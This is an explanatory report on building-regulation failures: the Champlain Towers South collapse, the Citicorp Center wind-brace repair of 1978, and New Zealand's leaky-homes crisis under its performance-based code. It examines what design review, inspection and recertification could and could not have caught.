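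In preliminary results, *NCST Investigation of the Champlain Towers South Collapse* (Sadek, Harris and colleagues, 2024) reported that several tower columns and many areas of the third floor, as well as the deck, fell short of the original code. The code limited vertical steel to 8 percent of a column's cross-section, because concrete does not flow properly between crowded bars. Where the bars overlapped, one column had 9.75 percent and another 12.2 percent. A plan checker could have applied this prescriptive limit from the drawings.

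Under the same heading, NIST includes "some limitations" in the codes themselves. According to Fadden and colleagues, one limitation is that the number 4 in the punching formula can overestimate the strength of a slab with little steel over its columns, and tests have shown failures at half the stress the formula allows. Fadden and Klein estimated that connection K-13.1 carried a load of 128 kips on the day of the collapse and, by the code's formula, had a capacity of 150 kips. The ratio of load to capacity was 0.85, so the connection should have held. When they replaced the 4 with a 3, the capacity fell to 113 kips and the ratio rose to 1.13, which predicts failure.

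The 1977 standard also did not require integrity reinforcement, steel placed so that a slab can hang from a column after the connection has failed. That requirement was added in 1989. These gaps help explain how the collapse happened, but they do little to excuse the design, since the deck did not meet even the lenient version of the formula.

The second cause was construction that departed from the drawings. The top steel should have been ¾ inch below the slab surface but was generally about 2 inches below it. Fadden and colleagues calculate that this reduced the effective depth from 8.125 to about 7 inches. In the illustrative calculation above, the capacity before reduction would drop from 182 to about 149 kips, a loss of 18 percent. The builders also spaced the top bars 20 to 40 percent too far apart near the columns and ran too few of them over the columns, in one example two in each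 direction where the drawings required four. No surviving records show whether the engineer approved these changes or an inspector saw them.

The third problem was added weight. The deck carried large planters that were not on the drawings, and palm trees grew in them for years. In 1996 and 1997, after leaks and rust had appeared, the association waterproofed the deck to protect the slab, but it also added load by laying new pavers on a bed of sand. ENR's *Pool Deck Deficiencies May Have Left Champlain Towers South Vulnerable Before Collapse* reports that the sand was 9 inches deep in some areas.

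The last factor was corrosion, which NIST thinks most likely used up the small margin that remained. The evidence for it is weaker than for the other causes. The steel recovered from the deck ranged from clean to badly corroded, and the team had few samples from the most critical connections. It relied on rusted bars found nearby, on tests showing that moderate corrosion can weaken a connection considerably, and on the absence of any other event to explain the timing. Fadden and colleagues saw only limited corrosion and call its significance unclear. They give more weight to concrete's tendency to weaken under sustained heavy load. NIST accepts that this effect may explain the final weeks and minutes, but not why the collapse took decades.

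The disagreement mainly affects the explanation of why the deck failed in 2021 rather than in 2011 or 2031, because both teams rank the design as the main reason it was so close to failure.

NIST also lists what most probably did not contribute significantly:

- vibrations from the construction of 87 Park, a tower next door
- foundation failure, sinkholes or uneven settlement
- hurricanes and storm surge
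- a vehicle impact, an explosion or an object dropped from a crane
- the roof work under way at the time

The neighbouring tower, 87 Park, had attracted the most suspicion. Its builders had driven steel sheets into the ground about 9 feet from the south wall of the Champlain basement. Residents felt the shaking, but the investigators used vibration records and computer models to show that it died away before it reached the critical connections. In 2022, four years before these findings, a judge approved a settlement of about $1 billion, including $272 million from defendants connected with 87 Park. The settlement did not determine what caused the collapse.

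On the foundations, Bell and colleagues reported that 70 borings and soundings showed no sign of large voids. They estimated that one column might have settled about ¼ inch more than its neighbours, which would have changed the load on nearby connections by less than 5 percent.

These are technical findings, not the final report, although Golden (2026) called them a final report in the Associated Press story *A deadly collapse at a Florida condo happened slowly over several weeks*. NIST had not yet issued the report or its recommendations when it last updated its transcript on August 26, 2026.

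### Why forty years of standing proved little

The code required the Champlain deck to be designed for a crowd weighing 100 pounds per square foot, with that load multiplied by 1.7 and the deck's own weight by 1.4. The deck never carried such a crowd, so the code's safety margin concealed a design error for most of the deck's life. On the night of the collapse, the estimated load on K-13.1 was less than half of the 266 kips in the design check.

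The deck's survival each year showed only that its strength exceeded that year's loads. A connection with 5 percent spare strength looks the same from the garage as one with 100 percent. Past years were also a poor guide to later ones, because new paving added load and rust weakened the deck. Fadden and colleagues think the deck had been close to its collapse load since at least 1996.

Nobody load-tested the deck. Surviving such a test would have been far better evidence, because testers can set the load well above what the deck would carry in use.

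The building's first reviewers had a better chance than anyone later to catch the errors, because they had the drawings and calculations before there was anything to repair. Investigators may never learn why the reviewers missed them, since NIST (2025) found no records from the original construction and few from the building's early life. Glenn Bell, who helps to lead the investigation, named why the problems were not discovered at the time as one of the investigation's two clear questions. His team also raised the possibility that mandatory special inspections give builders "a false sense of security", because builders expect somebody else to catch their mistakes.

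### Recertification and the warnings of 2018

From 1975, Miami-Dade County had an unusual safeguard for old buildings, requiring owners to have an engineer or architect inspect most buildings when they reached 40 years old. *Miami Dade County Building Recertification for Building Owners* (2022) traces this recertification programme to the collapse of a Miami building on August 5, 1974, which killed 7 people and injured 16. The federal Drug Enforcement Administration was leasing the building at the time. Champlain Towers South was going through recertification when it fell.

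Inspectors look mainly for decay. In guidelines that were still current after the collapse, Miami-Dade County (2025) tells them that, without obvious overloading or significant deterioration, there is "little need to verify the original design", because a building that still performs well has been "time tested". This is reasonable for most buildings, since most designs are sound and recalculating every one would be expensive. But it treats survival as proof of strength, and the decades that Champlain Towers South stood were very weak evidence that it was strong enough.

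The exceptions could have applied to the pool deck, which had extra paving and heavy planters and had leaked for decades. The association hired a consultant, Morabito, whose 2018 report found abundant cracking and broken concrete in the garage. According to Fadden and Klein's summary, the report noted that earlier repairs were failing because of poor workmanship, and it recommended completely removing and replacing the distressed slabs at the entrance and pool deck. That work would probably have required new structural calculations, which could have revealed that the old slab had never been strong enough.

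According to the minutes of a residents' meeting in November 2018, the town's building official said the building appeared to be in very good shape. The association did not carry out the recommended repairs right away. *Structural Building Codes and Standards Developers Respond to Champlain Towers South Collapse* (Foreman, Estrich and Lane, 2026) attributes this partly to a lack of money and possibly to a lack of perceived urgency. Owners can treat a report of leaks and cracked concrete as a list of maintenance work and put it off. They would have found it harder to put off acting on a finding that the deck had little more than half of its required strength.

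Fadden and Klein record in their slides that Morabito analysed the slab along one line of columns, and that it failed the punching shear check in every version of the analysis. They do not date this work there or say whether anyone acted on it. They include the failure of engineers responsible for repairs to identify the deficiency among the mistakes that seem to have contributed to the collapse. Several firms had worked on the deck and garage since 1996.

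One of those engineers, Greg Batista, looked at a leaking planter in 2017. Nine years later, he told FOX 13 News' *Surfside condo collapse* that he had immediately called it a structural problem, not a waterproofing one, though this is his own recollection. Fadden and colleagues also point to November 2020 photographs that show mineral deposits running down column L-13.1. They interpret the deposits as evidence that a punching crack had already formed. NIST describes the same column as having a history of water damage and dates its failure to mid-June 2021. Both could be right, since a crack can leak for months before the connection fails. However, an inspector who saw only the stains would have had to suspect the slab to interpret them as signs of a punching crack.

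### What Florida's new laws would catch

Florida's first response was Senate Bill 4-D, passed in May 2022, which requires a "milestone inspection" of condominium and cooperative buildings of three or more storeys. As first passed, the law required the inspection when a building reached 30 years of age, or 25 if it was within three miles of the coast, and every 10 years after that. It also requires reserve studies, which estimate the cost of future structural repairs so that associations can save for them.

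The legislature has amended the law twice. In 2023, Senate Bill 154 let local authorities decide where conditions such as salt water justify the earlier date. In 2025, House Bill 913 dealt largely with cost, because some owners had received very large bills for years of postponed repairs. *Investigators point to pool deck as origin of Champlain Towers South collapse* (Bustos, 2025) reports that associations may now fund reserves through a loan or line of credit and have more freedom to pause contributions while they make urgent repairs. The 2025 changes also extended the deadline for reserve studies and exempted some smaller buildings from them. Miami-Dade County changed its own programme to match and now requires recertification at 25 years on the coast and 30 inland.

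Under these rules, Champlain Towers South would have had its first inspection in about 2006 and its second in about 2016. Engineers would have reported the leaks and rust sooner, and the association would have had to plan for the repairs. On NIST's account, this might well have prevented the 2021 collapse, since corrosion was probably the last step leading to it.

An inspection would not necessarily have exposed the design error. Under the Florida statute, a milestone inspection is not meant to determine whether a building complies with the building code. In Miami-Dade County's programme, the inspector begins with a visual examination and looks for the effects of time on the original materials (Miami-Dade County, 2023). A slab that is too thin or has too few bars shows no such effects until it begins to fail, and an inspector cannot determine the depth of the top steel without radar or drilling.

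The updated guidelines described in Miami-Dade County's *Existing Building Inspection Workgroup MDC Presentation* partly close this gap. They require the inspector to try to review public records to understand the original design. Surfside still had the Champlain drawings, so an engineer who followed this instruction would have had everything needed for the punching calculation, but the guidelines do not call for a recalculation.

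Recalculation does find such errors. Fadden and colleagues name two condominiums, Riverview in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and Dockside in Charleston, South Carolina, where analysis and testing revealed severe punching shear deficiencies and the occupants had to leave. They recommend checking the punching strength of any flat plate that shows significant visible distress, using measurements of the slab as built. This would cost much less than checking every building, but it would miss a weak slab that has not yet cracked.

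National standards are moving in a similar direction. The 2025 edition of ACI 562, the American Concrete Institute's code for assessing and repairing existing structures, requires engineers to determine whether a structure has severe strength deficiencies. Foreman and colleagues note that the code gives no guidance on telling the owner or the authority how soon to act. The International Code Council is drafting a separate standard for inspecting existing buildings, which may call for a visual assessment by a licensed professional every 10 to 15 years. A professional assessing a deck like Champlain's could find only leaks unless something in the visual assessment prompted a strength calculation.

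## Citicorp Center, New York, 1978

Unlike the pool deck at Champlain Towers South, which failed a check that the code spelled out, Citicorp Center passed the wind check that its designers understood the code to require. In 1978, a year after the 59-storey bank headquarters in Manhattan was completed, its structural engineer, William LeMessurier, concluded that a storm blowing at one of its corners could bring it down. Morgenstern (1995) made the episode public 17 years later in *The Fifty-Nine-Story Crisis*, a New Yorker article that drew on interviews with LeMessurier and others, and on LeMessurier's confidential report, Project SERENE.

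### Why wind on the corners mattered

A church owned the northwest corner of the site. It let the bank build over its land in return for a new church in the same place, so the tower could not have a column at that corner. LeMessurier and the architect, Hugh Stubbins, put the tower on a central core and four columns nine storeys high, each under the middle of one side. The corners extend 72 feet beyond the columns.

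Forty-eight diagonal braces behind the tower's aluminium skin carry load from the corners to the middle of each side. They form six tiers, each eight storeys high, with two braces in a V on each side of the building. *Wind Effects on a Tall Building with Square Cross-Section* (Park, Duthinh et al., 2019) reports that the braces carry all of the wind's overturning force and half of the building's weight. A gap in the corner columns at the top of each tier made the structure easier to analyse by hand but left those columns unable to carry wind load.

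On an ordinary tower with continuous corner columns, the braces in a wall mainly resist wind blowing along that wall. A diagonal wind splits its force between two directions, so each brace usually carries less than it would in a head-on wind of the same total force. At Citicorp, braces from neighbouring walls met at corners with no continuous column to take the vertical part of their load, so the braces had to balance each other. A head-on wind therefore loaded all eight braces in a tier, and a diagonal wind loaded each brace from both directions. The two effects added together in four braces and cancelled out in the other four.

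A simplified calculation shows the size of the effect. If a diagonal wind has the same total force as a head-on wind, it pushes 0.71 times as hard in each of the two directions. In a brace where the effects add, the force is:

0.71 + 0.71 ≈ 1.4 times the force from a head-on wind

LeMessurier also calculated an increase of 40 percent in four of the eight braces in each tier.

### What the city's code required

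New York's 1970 code gave wind pressures in a short table, which NIST's *Blown Away* reproduces. The pressure rose with height, from 20 pounds per square foot below 100 feet to 35 above 600 feet. A designer multiplied these pressures by the area of a face and checked that the frame could resist the total. Morgenstern writes that the code required calculations only for perpendicular winds. Park and colleagues conclude more cautiously that the code "can be interpreted" this way for a square building.

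This caution is sensible, because a later version of the code, in Justia's *Wind Loads And Earthquake Loads* (2006), required designers to assume that wind could come "from any direction". A New York City memo about a steel frame that collapsed in Queens gives the same instruction alongside pressures from the same table. If the 1970 text included this instruction, the code covered corner winds in principle. According to a summary by UNC Charlotte, Eugene Kremer, a critic of LeMessurier's conduct, argues in *(Re)examining the Citicorp Case* (2003) that designers should have checked corner winds because codes require them to consider the most severe loading. But the table gave one pressure for each height, whatever the wind's direction, and a designer could take "any direction" to mean any of the four faces.

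A plan checker could therefore confirm the pressures, the areas and the strength of the frame without a second calculation for the corners. Omitting that calculation did little harm on most towers. Project SERENE noted that engineering literature and university courses generally did not discuss diagonal winds on ordinary rectangular buildings. A reviewer had to understand how Citicorp's braces worked to see that the building was different. An outside peer reviewer, of the kind Californian cities now use for some tall buildings, might have asked about this.

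### Two students and a change of joints

In May 1978, LeMessurier was planning two towers in Pittsburgh with similar braces. A steel company objected to the cost of welding the braces' joints, so he phoned his New York office for evidence that welding had worked at Citicorp. He learned that the Citicorp joints had bolts instead. Bethlehem Steel, which built the frame, had proposed the change to save money, and the New York office had accepted it on August 1, 1974.

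A full weld makes two pieces of steel as strong as one, so the engineer does not need to know the exact force in the joint. Bolts are cheaper, but the engineer must calculate that force to decide how many to use. LeMessurier thought the change to bolts was reasonable and did not worry about it at first. He said that nobody had consulted him about it and that he never knew who had done the calculations. ENR's *Author Details Citicorp Tower Design Error and the Race to Fix It*, a review of Michael Greenburg's 2025 book on the case, reports that a member of LeMessurier's New York partner firm held LeMessurier's own firm responsible for the change. As at the Hyatt Regency, a steel company's proposal had changed a critical connection, and the engineers who accepted it did not work out the full load.

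In June, a student phoned LeMessurier and said his professor thought the columns were in the wrong place. LeMessurier explained that they were in the best position to resist diagonal winds. He then decided to use the tower in a lecture to his own students and calculated how its braces would perform in such winds.

Another student, Diane Hartley, had already raised the matter with his firm while writing her Princeton University thesis on the tower. Whitbeck and Plosky (2006), in *William LeMessurier*, describe her dealings with Joel Weinstein, a junior engineer in the New York office. He sent her plans and calculations, and she noticed that no second engineer had initialled the calculations. Her own figures showed significantly higher stresses from diagonal winds. She asked for the firm's calculations for these winds but never received them. Weinstein assured her that the building was safe,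 and she quoted him in her thesis despite her own figures. Her supervisor, David Billington, questioned the inconsistency. It is uncertain how much her questions contributed to LeMessurier's recheck, since she never spoke to him. She had checked the design as a good reviewer would, but deferred to the firm because she was an undergraduate.

### From 40 percent to 160 percent

The braces could have carried 40 percent more force, but the bolted joints were more sensitive. Wind pulls a joint apart while the building's weight presses it together, so the bolts must resist only the difference. When the wind force rises, the weight stays the same, so the difference grows by a much larger percentage than the wind force does.

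The following numbers are illustrative, chosen to match the percentages that Morgenstern reports. Suppose a head-on wind pulls on a joint with 100 units of force and the building's weight presses it together with 75:

head-on wind: 100 − 75 = 25

diagonal wind: 140 − 75 = 65

The wind force has risen by 40 percent, but the force on the bolts has risen by 160 percent.

On July 24, LeMessurier flew to New York and found that his team had sized the bolts for perpendicular winds only. He also found an error unrelated to wind direction. The American Institute of Steel Construction's specification required a safety margin for joints in columns, but his team had classed the braces as trusses, which were exempt. In the example above, a safety factor of 2 would have raised the bolts' capacity from 25 units to 50, which is still too little for the diagonal wind.

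### The estimate of a sixteen-year storm

Two days later, LeMessurier took his figures to Alan Davenport at the University of Western Ontario, whose laboratory had tested models of the tower in a wind tunnel during its design. Davenport's team told him that the increase could exceed 40 percent in a real storm, because the building would vibrate. They used the test data to work out the wind force on each structural member, and LeMessurier checked the joints floor by floor. He concluded that the weakest joint was at the 30th floor and that the whole tower would collapse if that joint failed.

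Using the city's weather records, he estimated that a storm strong enough to break this joint would occur once every 16 years on average. The estimate assumed that the tower's tuned mass damper was not working. The damper was a 410-ton concrete block near the top of the building that slid on a film of oil to reduce swaying, and it needed electricity, which a storm could cut off. With the damper running, Morgenstern gives the interval as 55 years, while ASCE's *An inside look resolving the danger surrounding NYC's Citicorp Tower* (2025) gives annual odds of 1 in 50.

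If these estimates were right and the risk stayed constant, the chance of at least one such storm in 50 years was about 96 percent without the damper and 60 percent with it. Leslie Robertson, a structural engineer whom the insurers' lawyers brought in as an adviser, refused to count the damper as a safety device because nobody had proved its value as one.

### Welding at night

LeMessurier told Citicorp's executives about the problem on August 2. The plan was to weld two-inch-thick steel plates over more than 200 joints. Carpenters built plywood enclosures around the joints each evening, welders worked until 4 a.m., and cleaners finished before office staff arrived. LeMessurier kept recalculating which joint to repair next.

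On August 8, he explained the problem to the city's acting building commissioner and nine other officials. They asked a few technical questions, praised his honesty and agreed to the repair. The building authority had approved the tower without finding the problem, and now relied largely on the tower's designer to explain the danger and the remedy. Robertson, who provided a more independent check, insisted on a review of the whole structure. The review found the floors sound but led him to order extra bracing above the 14th floor.

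Robertson's office monitored strain gauges on the frame and received four wind forecasts a day. The police, the city and the Red Cross prepared to evacuate the tower and the surrounding neighbourhood. On September 1, Hurricane Ella was heading toward New York. LeMessurier estimated that the partly repaired tower could withstand a 200-year storm with the damper running, but the hurricane turned out to sea before reaching the city. The welders finished in October, and LeMessurier estimated that the repaired tower could withstand a 700-year storm without the damper.

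The public knew almost none of this. Citicorp's press release said the engineers "have assured us that there is no danger", and the bank attributed the work to new wind data. Davenport's laboratory had slightly raised its estimate of likely wind speeds, so this was partly true, but it was not the main reason. The building commissioner repeated the explanation to reporters, and a newspaper strike then ended most press coverage. LeMessurier defended the secrecy as a way to avoid panic. Arthur Nusbaum, who managed the construction, argued that punishing an engineer who reported his own mistake would discourage others from speaking up. That is a good reason to treat LeMessurier leniently, but not to mislead the people inside the tower, who had no chance to decide whether to stay away on a windy day. The argument about panic also no longer applied once the repair was complete. The continued secrecy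 kept designers of other unusual towers from learning about the danger, and Engineers Ireland notes that LeMessurier did not try to change the city's code. It also prevented engineers outside the small group involved from checking his calculations.

### The NIST re-analysis

Other engineers who re-examined the case reached a very different conclusion. Park, Duthinh, Simiu and Yeo, all at NIST, compared face winds and corner winds on a computer model of a similar tower. The original wind-tunnel data were still confidential, so they used measurements that Tokyo Polytechnic University had made on a plain square block. Its 500 sensors had recorded pressure 1,000 times a second for 30 seconds.

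The researchers used these records to calculate the force in each member at every instant, including the effects of the building's vibration, in a wind of about 100 miles per hour at roof level. They compared the forces in 12 members with those members' capacity. The overturning moment in the table measures the wind's tendency to tip the building over.

| | Wind on a face | Wind on a corner |
|---|---|---|
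| Peak overturning moment (billion newton-metres) | 6.58 | 4.35 |
| Highest force in a supporting column (million newtons) | 104 | 73.7 |
| Demand-to-capacity ratio, six braces | 0.72 to 0.82 | 0.53 to 0.61 |

Corner winds put about a quarter less demand on the braces than face winds, whereas LeMessurier had calculated 40 percent more. Part of the explanation is that a face wind pushes the building backward and also shakes it from side to side, as swirls of air break away from its sides. In this analysis, the sideways effect was larger than the backward push. Face winds therefore load the braces from both directions, which the code's table of steady pressures did not capture.

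NIST's account for general readers concludes that if the tower "had been safely designed for head-on winds", it would also have been safe in diagonal winds, whether its joints were bolted or welded, and its braces would not have needed strengthening.

The study is limited because the Tokyo block stood alone in open terrain, while Citicorp had tall neighbours, and because the model left out the wind on the tower's wedge-shaped top. Park and colleagues thought the missing top should not affect the comparison, but said that without the original tests they could not tell how the neighbours would affect it.

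Dat Duthinh later gained access to the laboratory's 1975 results, which covered winds at ten-degree intervals around the tower. In *Modern reassessment of the Citicorp building design wind loads*, Duthinh notes that the tests had included buildings within 2,000 feet. LeMessurier had said in a 1995 lecture that the tests showed higher overturning moments from face winds. Duthinh thinks the alarm came from the way LeMessurier combined the loads. The computers of the time could not calculate the changing force in every brace, so LeMessurier appears to have treated a corner wind as two full face winds acting together. This doubles the force in some braces, but the two loads actually fluctuate and do not peak at the same time.

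This reconstruction is plausible, but it rests partly on a sketch from the lecture. Duthinh himself finds the error surprising, because LeMessurier had consulted Davenport, who had developed ways of dealing with fluctuating wind. In Morgenstern's account, Davenport's team also supplied forces for each member, which suggests a more detailed analysis than adding the wind loads on two faces.

Duthinh also cites a current American standard, under which designers apply 75 percent of each wind load when both act at once. In the simplified model of the braces, this produces 50 percent more force than one face wind, which is less than double but slightly above LeMessurier's original figure of 40 percent. An engineer who applied the standard to Citicorp's braces today would still find that the combined load governed.

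A more serious difficulty is that the NIST study compares two wind directions but does not test the tower as built. Without a complete set of blueprints, Park and colleagues chose their own member sizes and adjusted them until the model was strong enough. They did not analyse the actual bolts, which lacked the safety margin for column joints in any wind. Engineers Ireland reports that some of LeMessurier's close collaborators said the building had more defects than The New Yorker revealed. LeMessurier could therefore have been right that the tower was dangerous even if he was wrong about corner winds.

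Settling the question would require analyzing the real joints with the original wind data. Park and colleagues had neither, and Duthinh obtained the data but did not report a new analysis of the joints. Repairing the tower was still the sensible choice in 1978, since the repair cost several million dollars and the best available estimate was a substantial chance of collapse. But the disagreement shows how hard the design would have been to judge before construction. An official reviewing the drawings in the early 1970s would have had to decide how two fluctuating wind loads combined in an unfamiliar system of braces, which specialists with far better tools still disagree about.

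## New Zealand's performance-based code and the leaky homes

New Zealand's leaky homes were tens of thousands of houses and flats that most people would have called ordinary, unlike Citicorp Center, a single unusual tower whose design specialists have been able to revisit for decades. Designers and builders had changed several details of the homes' outside walls within a few years, and councils and private certifiers approved the results one building at a time. The code specified what a wall had to achieve but gave them almost no way to check whether it would.

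### The Building Act 1991

New Zealand's builders had complained about the cost of building controls since the late 1970s. Nineteen government departments administered provisions in more than 30 Acts, and councils added bylaws that varied around the country. The Building Act 1991 replaced these controls with one national code, in force from January 1, 1993. In February 2002 the Building Industry Authority, the national regulator, appointed Hunn, Bond and Kernohan to find out why new homes were leaking, and their *Report of the Overview Group on the Weathertightness of Buildings* (2002) describes how the new system worked.

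Councils had to approve acceptable solutions, but for an alternative solution they first had to be "satisfied on reasonable grounds" that it would perform as the code required. An owner could instead hire a private certifier, approved by the regulator, to do the technical check, and the council had to accept the certifier's certificate. The Act did not require anyone to inspect a building during construction.

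Clause E2, on external moisture, requires roofs and exterior walls to "prevent the penetration of water that could cause undue dampness" or damage parts of the building. Its objective was to protect people from illness and injury. The code's handbook said that the controls did not protect an owner's economic interests, although a leak was much more likely to cost the owner money than to injure anyone.

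The supporting documents added little to the clause. The verification method, which should have shown how to test a wall, was nine lines long and mostly referred readers to a joint Australian and New Zealand test standard. A former architect recalls in the trade magazine Building Today that the original acceptable solution covered three types of wall cladding only nominally and did not effectively cover windows. The clause on structure, by contrast, had detailed solutions and criteria to check against, and officials told Hunn and colleagues that checking and inspection shifted toward structure as a result.

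### How the walls rotted

From the mid-1990s, a "Mediterranean" style of house became popular, especially in the big cities, where land was expensive and the style allowed a larger house on a given plot. These houses had plastered walls, balconies enclosed by solid walls, few or no eaves, and often more than one level. Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry* describes the usual wall as a timber frame covered with monolithic cladding, a continuous skin of fibre cement, stucco or plaster-coated polystyrene. The outer face and its sealed joints were supposed to keep out all the water. Many of these walls had no drainage cavity behind the cladding, and from 1995 the framing timber was often untreated.

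Without eaves, more rain hits the wall, and New Zealand's heavy rain often comes with wind that drives it into cracks. The cladding was rigid, but the timber frame behind it shrank as it dried and moved in wind and small earthquakes, so cracks were likely to open at the joints between panels, between storeys and around windows. Flashings, strips that direct water back outside, should have protected these joints, but builders often fitted them badly or left them out and relied on sealant. On balconies, water also commonly got in where handrail posts were fixed through the top of the wall.

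Water that got behind the cladding soaked into the frame and stayed there, because these walls lacked a cavity that would have let much of it drain and helped the wall dry. Fungi then attacked the wood. Treated timber also decays if it stays wet, but untreated timber seemed to rot faster and over a wider area. Hunn's group saw houses in which large parts of the frame had rotted within two years of construction. Its first recommendation was to warn the public that balconies supported by untreated timber could collapse.

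By the final inspection, plaster and paint hid the frame and most of the flashings. The timber had not yet rotted and the sealant was new, so a wall that would fail looked the same as one that would last. An inspector could have checked the flashings before the cladding went on, but Hunn and colleagues found little evidence of such inspections. Several people told them that inspection fees at market rates would not cover one. The drawings also seldom showed the joints in enough detail to reveal a fault.

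Buyers knew even less than inspectors. The house had a clean wall and usually a code compliance certificate. The fine print in manufacturers' literature called for cleaning and inspecting the coating and sealant at least once a year, but most owners didn't know this.

### What councils accepted as evidence

The new claddings were mostly alternative solutions, so somebody had to show that they would keep water out. Councils and certifiers lacked the expertise to judge this themselves and relied on product appraisals, most of them from the Building Research Association of New Zealand (BRANZ), the country's main building research organisation.

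BRANZ had appraised about 26 cladding systems. Hunn and colleagues knew of no specific test of whether rain got through them, and the appraisals they reviewed did not mention the test standard named in the code's verification method. In an appraisal, BRANZ typically said that the product would meet the code, or contribute to meeting it, if it was designed, installed and maintained as the certificate specified. A council official still had to check whether the flashings around a particular window would work, but often no one did. Councils' lawyers advised that the appraisal was reasonable grounds by itself.

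The Act provided a stricter route, in which the Building Industry Authority could accredit a product that councils then had to accept. By 2002, the authority had granted 11 accreditations, none for cladding. Manufacturers who applied had not supplied enough evidence, and they had little reason to continue because councils accepted an appraisal anyway. Hunn and colleagues concluded that it had mostly become too easy to get alternative solutions for cladding approved, although designers commonly complained that councils made alternative solutions too hard to approve.

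### The number of homes and the cost

Early evidence came from a private surveying firm, which inspected 287 houses for prospective buyers and found that about 60 percent let in an unacceptable amount of moisture. The sample was not random and included houses from before the 1920s, so it could not give a national rate.

Hunn and colleagues roughly estimated that if half the apartments with monolithic cladding built over the previous decade needed repairs costing NZ$20,000 each, the bill would be NZ$120 million to NZ$240 million. Some people told them that even this was too high.

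Most later writers use the estimate from a PricewaterhouseCoopers report that the government released in December 2009. According to Layton's summary, between 22,000 and 89,000 homes built from 1992 to 2008 had weathertightness problems. The report's "consensus" figure was 42,000 homes, with repairs and associated costs such as legal fees totalling NZ$11.3 billion in 2008 dollars. An expert panel, which included representatives of home owners and building surveyors, thought that 89,000 homes would fail, at a cost of almost NZ$23 billion. According to Building Today's *Weathertightness*, officials thought this estimate was probably too high.

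Both later estimates come to about NZ$260,000 to NZ$270,000 per home, so they differ mainly in the number of homes expected to fail. The 2002 estimate was low partly because it covered only apartments and partly because it was based on a repair bill less than a tenth as large. A NZ$20,000 repair is appropriate for a leaking joint, but the panel put the average cost of recladding a whole house at NZ$300,000.

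### Accountability and slow feedback

May (2004), in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes*, argues that New Zealand gave builders freedom without holding anyone accountable for the results. He calls such accountability the "Achilles' heel" of performance-based regulation. According to May, a "race to the bottom" followed because developers could choose a district with a lenient council, then choose between that council and a private certifier, and some councils avoided being strict because they wanted development.

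The 2002 inquiry supports much of this. Some councils judged their staff by how many consents they issued and how quickly, and some favoured letting trusted contractors inspect their own work. The evidence against private certifiers is weaker. May calls them poorly trained, but the people who spoke to Hunn's group saw little difference between certifiers and councils. Competition could have lowered the standards of both, or both may have lacked a way to judge the walls.

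Developers could also escape accountability by liquidating the company when a project ended, before the rot appeared, and the inquiry heard of many cases of this. Layton notes that a 2009 government review found many designers who thought meeting the code was the builder's responsibility, and many builders who thought it was the council's.

Delay made all of this worse, because walls leaked for years before owners complained. News of the leaks then spread slowly. Owners worried about the value of their homes, and most legal claims ended in private settlements, many with confidentiality agreements, so other councils could not learn from them. Symptoms began to appear in the mid-1990s, and thousands of similar homes were built before the regulator told its minister about the problem. Scoop's *Government strengthens BIA, welcomes Hunn report* records that the regulator did not do so until April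 30, 2002, and that its chairman later apologised for the delay.

May argues that walls would have leaked under the old prescriptive rules too, but that somebody would very likely have caught the problem before it became a crisis. North American evidence clearly supports the first claim, because Vancouver and parts of the United States had more prescriptive codes and similar failures. It gives less support to the second. Hunn and colleagues repeat a report that builders put up 800 low-rise apartment complexes in Vancouver between 1980 and 1995 and that more than half leaked, affecting about 50,000 units. Vancouver's regulators also acted late, trying new guidelines in 1993 and imposing a moratorium on most cladding of this type in January 1996.

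New Zealand's regulator could have learned from North America that this kind of wall was dangerous in a wet climate, without waiting for local walls to rot. Vancouver's moratorium came six years before the Hunn inquiry, and North Carolina began requiring drainage behind such cladding in 1997.

### Decisions about an untried wall

Peter Mumford's thesis, *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation* (2010), examines decisions made under the new system, drawing on official determinations, court cases and reviews of the failures. Under the old standards, technology changed in small steps by trial and error, and committees put what builders had learned into the next edition. The 1991 system allowed much larger steps, so officials had to make harder judgements. It also displaced the institutions that had pooled the knowledge officials needed to make them. Few people noticed how much had changed, and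 nothing replaced those institutions.

The former architect in Building Today describes one such institution, the Ministry of Works, from experience. Its engineers and architects researched materials and building methods and sat on the standards committees, and the ministry's own requirements often became part of the next national standard. The government disbanded the ministry. BRANZ recorded little research on weathertightness over the 20 years before 2002. Both facts fit Mumford's account well.

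However, some of the ignorance was avoidable. A test standard existed, but people did not use it. Canadian researchers had published findings on leaking cladding in 1996. Officials in 1998 could have asked for a rain test and a drained cavity, even though they could not have known exactly how a particular wall would age.

Mumford suggests treating new technologies as explicit experiments. Zuccollo and Hensen (2012), in *Weathertight buildings*, give the example of a regulator allowing 1,000 houses of a new design and monitoring them before allowing more. They doubt that this would work for houses, because a trial long enough to reveal slow failures could outlast the innovation. The expert panel, for example, expected 80 to 100 percent of homes with monolithic cladding to fail within 15 years, which is a long time for a builder to wait for a trial's result. Still, Hunn's group found serious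 rot within two years, so opening up a few dozen walls in 1997 would probably have given the regulator enough evidence to stop.

### Was the performance-based code to blame?

Zuccollo and Hensen dispute the usual account that the switch from prescriptive rules caused the crisis. They point out that people chose the Mediterranean style and untreated timber at different times and for different reasons. Each change removed one of the defences that had kept conventional houses dry, and nobody foresaw the effect of losing them all. On this view, a stricter regulator could not have prevented the crisis by refusing any single decision. Prescriptive rules also fail when their assumptions are wrong, as with houses in Christchurch that met the code but stood on ground that performed poorly in the earthquakes of 2010 and 2011.

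This explains how sensible people could approve a bad wall, but it does less to excuse the code. A wall's defences work together, so somebody needed to assess the whole wall, yet the 1991 system allowed a cladding to be used after an appraisal of the product alone. *Weathertight Buildings and Performance-based Regulation*, a later chapter by the same two authors and a third (Zuccollo, Hensen and Yeabsley), lists weak feedback and unclear accountability among the system's faults. Their view is close to that of May, who also thinks the fault lay in how New Zealand ran the system, not in performance rules as such.

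Their other argument is about cost. It relies on Layton, who asked whether the 1991 reform left the country worse off overall and reduced the NZ$11.3 billion in several steps:

| Adjustment | Cost in NZ$ billion |
|---|---|
| PricewaterhouseCoopers estimate, 2008 prices | 11.3 |
| Converted to 1991 prices | 5.6 |
| Discounted to 1991 at 8 percent a year | 1.9 |
| Without failures likely under the old rules too | 1.46 |
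| Without sales tax | 1.30 |
| With 10 percent added for other buildings | 1.43 |

Discounting counts a cost for less the later it falls. To remove the failures that would have happened anyway, Layton took May's opinion and assumed that the old system would have needed three years to recognise the problem. He then compared the remaining cost with all the building work done from 1993 to 2005, which was worth NZ$77.44 billion in 1991 prices:

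1.43 ÷ 77.44 ≈ 1.8 percent

Leaving aside the effects on people's health, the reform could have paid for itself if the freedom to innovate raised construction productivity by more than about 1.8 percent on average.

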